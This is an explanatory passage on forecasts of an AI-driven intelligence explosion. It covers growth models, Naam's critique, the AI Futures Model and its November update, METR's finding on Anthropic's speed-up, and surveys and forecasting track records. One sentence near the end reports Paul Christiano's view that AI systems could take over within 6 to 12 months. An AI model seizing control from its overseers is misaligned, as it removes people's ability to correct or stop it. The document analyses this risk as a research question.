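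Forethought expects training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut the length of its training runs to a third and still use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model.

Progress still accelerates if some efficiency gains go toward shortening training runs, but more slowly. Suppose *r* is 1.5, so each doubling of efficiency would normally take 79% as long as the last. To keep training runs from falling behind, the company uses one-sixth of each doubling (on a logarithmic scale) to shorten them and the rest to improve its AI workforce. The workforce then grows 1.78-fold with each doubling instead of twofold, so each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. The runs also shrink to 89% of their previous length, so they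 keep pace.

This works only as long as training runs can keep getting shorter, since a minimum run length would set a minimum generation time like the one Ord describes. Companies can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly training an existing model further instead of training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far such methods can go.

Other work also has to be done in sequence. The standard growth model sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. This makes little difference when a workforce grows by a few percent a year, but it could make an enormous difference after full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power alone could run AI equivalent to between 2 million and 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's models.

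Suppose a company goes from 2,000 researchers to 20 million. With no penalty for parallel work (λ = 1), research would become 10,000 times as fast, and software efficiency would double in 20 minutes instead of 4.5 months, which is less time than many experiments take to run. If λ is 0.5, research becomes only 100 times as fast and the doubling takes a day and a half. If λ is 0.25, research becomes 10 times as fast and the doubling takes two weeks.

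Writing for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill make the same objection. They argue that even infinitely many copies of an outstanding researcher could not finish all of AI research in five minutes, because they would have to wait for results and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They describe an alternative equation by Phil Trammell in which the quality of the software limits how much progress extra researchers can make at any moment. This equation is more realistic but harder to estimate, since nobody has seen research effort grow 10,000-fold in any field.

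Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* expects the losses to grow as companies add more agents and compute, because more of the work is repeated or wasted. The essay also draws on the "complexity brake", an older idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that progress gets harder as science gets closer to understanding intelligence. Estimates of *r* already include the usual diminishing returns, so Lambert's argument adds something only if returns fall faster than they have in the past. That could happen if companies add agents far faster than they ever hired people.

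### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Naam (2026) argues that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to become about 5 to 10 times stronger before progress could sustain itself. He agrees that AI already helps improve AI and is superhuman at some narrow tasks. But he thinks that real research is much harder than benchmarks, that impressive figures for AI's output translate into much smaller gains in progress, and that companies need exponentially more resources to maintain the current pace. Better AI may therefore be necessary to keep progress from slowing. When he wrote in September 2026, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

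Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the threshold is a gain of about 15% in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table applies this threshold to the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained up to Claude Opus 4.8. For different values of the labour uplift from those points, it shows how much stronger the loop would have to be to reach the threshold, first if the whole uplift speeds up research and then if labour has a weight of one-half.

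| Labour uplift over 16 points | Loop must be stronger by, with full effect | With labour's weight one-half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 5.4 times | 11 times |
| 4 times | 1.7 times | 3.4 times |
| 10 times | None | 2.0 times |

An uplift of 1.55, Redwood Research's guess for Mythos Preview in the spring, gives almost exactly Naam's range. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's employees reported at about the same time gives a much smaller gap. So Naam and people who think the threshold is close disagree mostly about how much AI speeds up researchers. The tenfold case makes the loop look somewhat stronger than it is, because Anthropic's latest models have gained further points since Opus 4.8 and the same uplift would be spread over more points.

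Chan and colleagues cite the same model for a different conclusion, that the gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold but those from newer systems are probably getting close. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the economists who built the model, calls its numbers a very loose first draft. The economists say the least certain part is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as AI becomes more capable, which Naam's multiple depends on, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

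Naam's figure also describes the loop as it is now, while estimates of *r* describe one in which AI does all the research, so both can be right. In Davidson and colleagues' network model, the strength of a single loop is the share of research that AI does multiplied by *r*, and the threshold for the loop to sustain itself is 1. With Anthropic's figure of 26% for August and Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* for vision and language, the strength was 0.33 to 0.49, so it would have had to be two to three times greater. With the 1% for March, it would have had to be more than 50 times greater. If automation continues, a loop that is far too weak today could therefore pass the threshold within a few years, once AI does 53% of the research by the language estimate or 79% by the vision one.

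But Naam doubts that even fully autonomous AI research would cause a runaway explosion. That requires assuming either that *r* is low or that something estimates of *r* ignore, such as a shortage of experiments, would stop progress from accelerating. A labour weight of one-third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, would be enough to prevent acceleration. If researchers can easily replace compute, as in Whitfill and Wu's first result, a shortage of experiments would no longer be an obstacle.

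METR's assessment of Anthropic, which came after Naam's essay, is relevant to part of it. If Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, there is now a sign of acceleration, at least on well-specified tasks. If AI caused most of that acceleration, the labour uplift is probably nearer to the bottom of the table than the top, and Naam's multiple is too high.

The assessment can't show whether the loop would sustain itself, though, because Anthropic's staff and computing power kept growing throughout. Even a loop well below the threshold for sustaining itself can double the pace of progress. If every gain in software leads to a further gain half as large, the effect of outside growth in staff and chips adds up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or twice as much progress as there would be without AI. Such a loop fades when the outside growth stops. To distinguish it from a self-sustaining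 loop, a company would have to hold its staff and chips fixed and see whether progress still sped up, or publish enough about its research inputs and algorithms for others to estimate the difference.

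## Forecasts that put dates on the feedback

No company has published such a test, so forecasters who want a date for AGI or superintelligence have to simulate the feedback. They start with today's compute, staff and software, model AI taking over more and more of the research, and calculate how many months pass before AI can do all of it. Small differences in how much they assume AI helps along the way can move the date by years.

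In 2023, before the network model described above, Tom Davidson built an influential compute-centric model of this feedback. In it, each level of automation requires a certain amount of effective compute. His central guess was that AI able to do all cognitive work would need about 10,000 times as much as AI able to do a fifth of it. As AI does more of the work, it attracts more investment and speeds up research on software and chips, so effective compute grows faster. His median estimate for going from a fifth to all of it was about three years. At the fiftyfold annual growth implied by Ho's estimate, a 10,000-fold increase would take 2.4 years even without feedback.

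Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) added a fuller economy, in which investors decide how much to spend on compute based on what automation will earn them. Both models depend on the amount of effective compute that full automation requires, which nobody can observe. Later forecasters have tried to infer it from what AI already does for researchers.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

The most closely watched model of this kind is the AI Futures Model, released on December 31, 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. The group was already known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

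The model simulates a leading AI company and records when it reaches several milestones.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
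| Superintelligence | AI is ahead of the best people by twice as much as they are ahead of a typical professional |

The group sometimes calls the third milestone AGI, a stricter definition than the ability to do roughly the full range of human cognitive work.

The main inputs are forecasts of the company's compute and human staff. At each step, the model multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute, which determines how many coding tasks AI can do and how well. It combines AI's coding with people's to get the total coding labour *L*. Coding labour and experiment compute *K* together determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste *T* determines how much it learns from each one. Research effort is then

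$$R = T \times F(L, K)$$

where *F* allows coding labour to make up for missing compute only to a limited extent. The effort raises software efficiency, with diminishing returns, and the next step starts from a higher level of effective compute.

AI contributes to research through coding and through research taste, the judgment of which experiments to run. Better coding helps first, but a company with unlimited programmers still has to wait for chips to run its experiments. Better taste multiplies the value of every experiment, so it matters more once coding is automated.

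Taste is also much harder to measure. The group expresses it in standard deviations among human researchers and assumes that the best researchers get about four times as much out of the same experiments as a typical one. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI's taste rises by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and co-author Eli Lifland estimated 2.3. On a bell curve, the best researcher in a thousand is about 3 standard deviations above the median. At Kokotajlo's rate, AI would go from the median to that level in a year at the 2025 pace, or in six months at twice that pace.

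#### A date from three guesses

The group's simplest method for dating the automated coder shows how much depends on judgement. It uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method extrapolates the uplift minus 1. If that quantity doubles every *D* months, the time until the uplift grows from *u* to the level *U* that marks an automated coder is

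$$D \times \log_2\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right)\ \text{months}$$

In August, Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the required uplift at 20. On these figures, uplift would reach 20 after 21 months, in May 2028. The table keeps the required uplift at 20 and varies the other two figures.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Automated coder if doubling takes 5 months | If it takes 3.5 months |
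|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

All these starting values had some support. An uplift of 1.2 was close to the result of METR's follow-up trial with developers, and 4 came from Anthropic's staff survey. The surveys also implied that uplift minus 1 had doubled in about two months. The group lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the unusually strong Mythos Preview had arrived ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly deferring to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

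The forecasters also adjust the full model's results by hand. In August, Brendan Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% to allow for mistakes in the model and factors it leaves out. Lifland had made a similar correction to the group's earlier model, moving its median for a slightly stronger milestone from December 2028 to 2030.

### Later, then earlier

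Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a later note that the year in *AI 2027* was their most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication, and suggests reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. The rest of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

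The December model gave even later dates, mainly because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. If an automated coder is five years away at the old pace of progress, an average speed-up of 1.5 times shortens the wait to 3.3 years, while a speed-up of 1.1 times shortens it only to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

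Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made both timelines much shorter, moving Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. The main evidence was the growth of METR's time horizon. New models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend of the previous two years, and METR's revised measurements made that trend steeper. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Opus 4.6, he also lowered the horizon that an automated coder would need, measured at 80% success, from three years of work to one.

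These two changes explain most of the shift in his date. At the end of 2025, late 2029 was about 47 months away, or 8.5 doublings at the old rate. Reducing the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, and the remaining 7 take 28 months at the new rate, which gives April 2028. The full model is more complicated, but a judgement about one impressive system still accounted for about six months of the change.

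The August update added coding uplift and company revenue as alternatives to the time horizon, because it is unclear what horizon would correspond to an automated coder. Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same date. He saw this as a reason for more confidence, although he had chosen the parameters for all three himself. The dates moved only slightly earlier. The group also clarified that its forecasts assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or voluntary pause.

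### The November update

The modelers had not expected what METR found at Anthropic. On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The speed-up also came about five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

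All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, whose earlier forecast was the soonest, had given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues checked the date for a superhuman AI researcher with several methods.

| Method | Date | Main weakness |
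|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | Taste is hard to measure |
| Extend employees' reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Employees may overestimate |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research work that AI does | Late 2027 | The last tasks may be the hardest |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 | Depends on when AI's help began |
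| Davidson's new toy model | During 2027 | Assumes a software intelligence explosion |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | Most runs had ruled that speed-up out |

A rough check of the third method uses the automated share of Anthropic's work, which rose by 5 percentage points a month between March and August, when it reached 26%. At that rate, it would reach 100% in November 2027. But shares like this seldom rise at a constant rate all the way to 100%, and the last tasks to be automated may include choosing what to research.

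For the last and most elaborate method, Lifland and colleagues ran the August model many times with different parameters and kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. In a typical run that they kept, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. If taste then improved at Kokotajlo's rate, with progress at 1.7 times the old pace, AI would reach the level of the best researcher in a thousand in about seven months. Further acceleration shortens this, which helps explain why the model gives a date as early as February.

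When Lifland and colleagues also required runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later because those runs had slower growth. Keeping only the runs that match an observation does not fix a model that made the observation nearly impossible, because the remaining runs are the model's most extreme and may match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

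The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it appears, since most of them use data from Anthropic. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 times is right, AI's own contribution is about 1.3 times rather than 1.7, which would still be a surprise, but a much smaller one. The forecast of February 2027 depends entirely on METR's estimate. The November update doesn't, because employees' reports and the automation figures would still imply dates in late 2027 or 2028.

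### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra drew a similar conclusion without a large simulation. She calculated that AI may be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, and pointed out that better models should speed them up further, so they would produce still better models sooner. She wrote that a naive extrapolation of this implies superintelligence within a year.

How much progress happens in that year depends on whether the acceleration continues. If progress stays at twice its old pace, the year's total equals two years of progress at the old pace. If the pace keeps doubling from there every six months, the total is 4.3 years' worth, and if it doubles every three months, almost 11.

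Cotra made the extrapolation conditional on acceleration compounding. She called the tenfold uplift very uncertain and said that much more or much less was plausible. Her own calculation gives a reason to doubt the extrapolation, because the uplift already has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old pace, and it would have to grow even faster for the pace to keep doubling.

Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that such forecasts tend to merge. He becomes much more confident that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. The main uncertainty is whether a shortage of compute for experiments will eventually hold back the research. He argues that a twofold speed-up from extra labour already rules out the strongest versions of the view that it will. The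 ceiling formula from the previous section supports this. At an elasticity of 0.5, it limits the speed-up in software research to twofold, and doubling Anthropic's overall progress would take more than that. But a somewhat higher elasticity gives a fourfold limit, which would still stop an explosion soon after it began.

### Doubts about 2027

Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first but became less comfortable with them over the following weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that experiment compute probably drove part of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as a major cause, but a company can also give its researchers more chips for experiments. In Cotra's formula with equal weights, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes a labour uplift of about 6. If experiment compute had also grown to twice what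 the old trend implied, an uplift of about 3 would be enough. Davidson's argument against a compute bottleneck would also be weaker, because some of the speed-up would have come from easing such a bottleneck.

Tadepalli also objects that METR measured progress in automating AI research, whereas many people with later forecasts doubt the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that beats experts at nearly everything. That step may require data that accumulate slowly in other fields. The AI Futures Model treats it as one more milestone on the same path, so faster research automatically brings it closer. METR's evidence does not support that assumption.

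A variant of the model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) shows how much the assumption matters. It splits research taste into two skills. One is predicting which small experiments will work at scale, which a company can check fairly quickly. The other is knowing whether a better score means a better model, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027, a month before the AI Futures Project's median. If the second improves by only 0.5, the date moves to February 2029, which is still only a little over two years away. Nobody has measured either rate well enough to choose between these dates.

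Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a serious possibility, but that some people are now wrong to treat it as the baseline. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In November, these forecasters therefore disagreed mostly about whether the date was one year away or two to four. Naam, who doubts that the loop is close to sustaining itself, gave no date in his September essay.

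### Why six weeks' delay saves only days

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Using the same forecasting model, the AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

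The effect is so small because research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep finding better methods for the delayed run to use, so it should produce a better model than it would have in November. The company mainly loses the extra research help the new model would have given during those six weeks. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but even a week would be only a sixth of the delay to the run.

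A waiting period delays the feedback directly, because a company must wait a set time before using a finished model to improve the next one. Amodei said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and top-expert-dominating AI by about four weeks. For the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed for legislation, Lifland's estimates are about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. All these estimates are medians of wide distributions, and those for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

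The comparison with the training delay depends heavily on the model's assumptions about where progress comes from. If large pretraining runs bring gains that smaller experiments and further training can't, as the history of the Transformer suggests they might, delaying a run would set a company back by more than a few days.

### What surveys and interviews add

Researchers outside the forecasting groups have generally expected slower progress. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. That 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, which had put it at 2060.

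The question's wording affected the answers even more than the year did. The 50% date for machines being able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the respondents can't have had a settled view of the date. The survey also predates reasoning models and useful coding agents, so it is a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

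Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in the late summer of 2025. Most expected AI to go from assisting researchers to doing AI research by itself, but they disagreed about what would follow. Academics doubted explosive growth more than company staff did. Company staff see unreleased models and know how much these help, so their view deserves some extra weight. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies, and staff have more reason to believe in their employer's product. Interviews with 25 people chosen for their prominence can't show how much each of these factors explains the disagreement.

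METR asked more directly about feedback in a small pilot study published in 2025. AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Both groups thought this was unlikely, but the chance they gave it was far from negligible. A year later, METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before, and the upper part of its range included three times as fast. The participants may still turn out to be right, since that estimate covers one company's progress on well-specified tasks rather than progress across the field.

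### The record so far

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and so did Todd, even though many readers had accused his March 2025 article of repeating company hype. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests assuming that what they predict for six months' time will happen in 6 to 18 months, a rule that would have worked well.

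Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, saw fairly strong arguments that companies would soon scale up reinforcement learning enough to produce a sudden jump. One sign of such a jump would have been a time horizon of eight hours by August. As Greenblatt (2025) explains in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the jump didn't come. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress was faster but fairly steady. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and at that rate, reaching eight hours would take about eight more months.

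*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, at least at first. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65%, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. The pace varied widely between quantities. Lifland and Kokotajlo's early estimate of AI's contribution to research had advanced at only 17% of the predicted pace, while company revenue was at about 80% and has since overtaken the prediction.

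Uplift matters most for the feedback loop, and by November the authors had moved from judging it far behind the scenario to judging it five months ahead. Research at Anthropic can hardly have changed that much in nine months, and METR dates the start of the faster progress to October 2025, before Lifland and Kokotajlo published their grades. Part of the change in the authors' estimate must therefore come from better information about the company, and part from how they interpret that information. The December model had moved its dates later because AI was expected to help less before full automation. If METR is right, that revision went in the wrong direction.

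Sceptics of 2027 have not been proved wrong either. In 2025, *my ai predictions for 2027* predicted that AI would have fallen short of the scenario by Christmas 2027. A member of the team behind the scenario replied that the whole team by then expected later dates too. Since November, the team has returned to 2027, so the two sides disagree again.

A good record of forecasting benchmarks and revenue is only limited evidence that someone can predict what happens after AI does all the research, since no forecast about that stage can be checked yet. Cotra came third among more than 400 people in a survey of forecasts for 2025, according to Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. This is a reason to take her judgement seriously, but the questions covered one year in which existing trends mostly continued. Whoever expected the fastest progress tends to score well over a fast period, whether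 or not they understood its causes.
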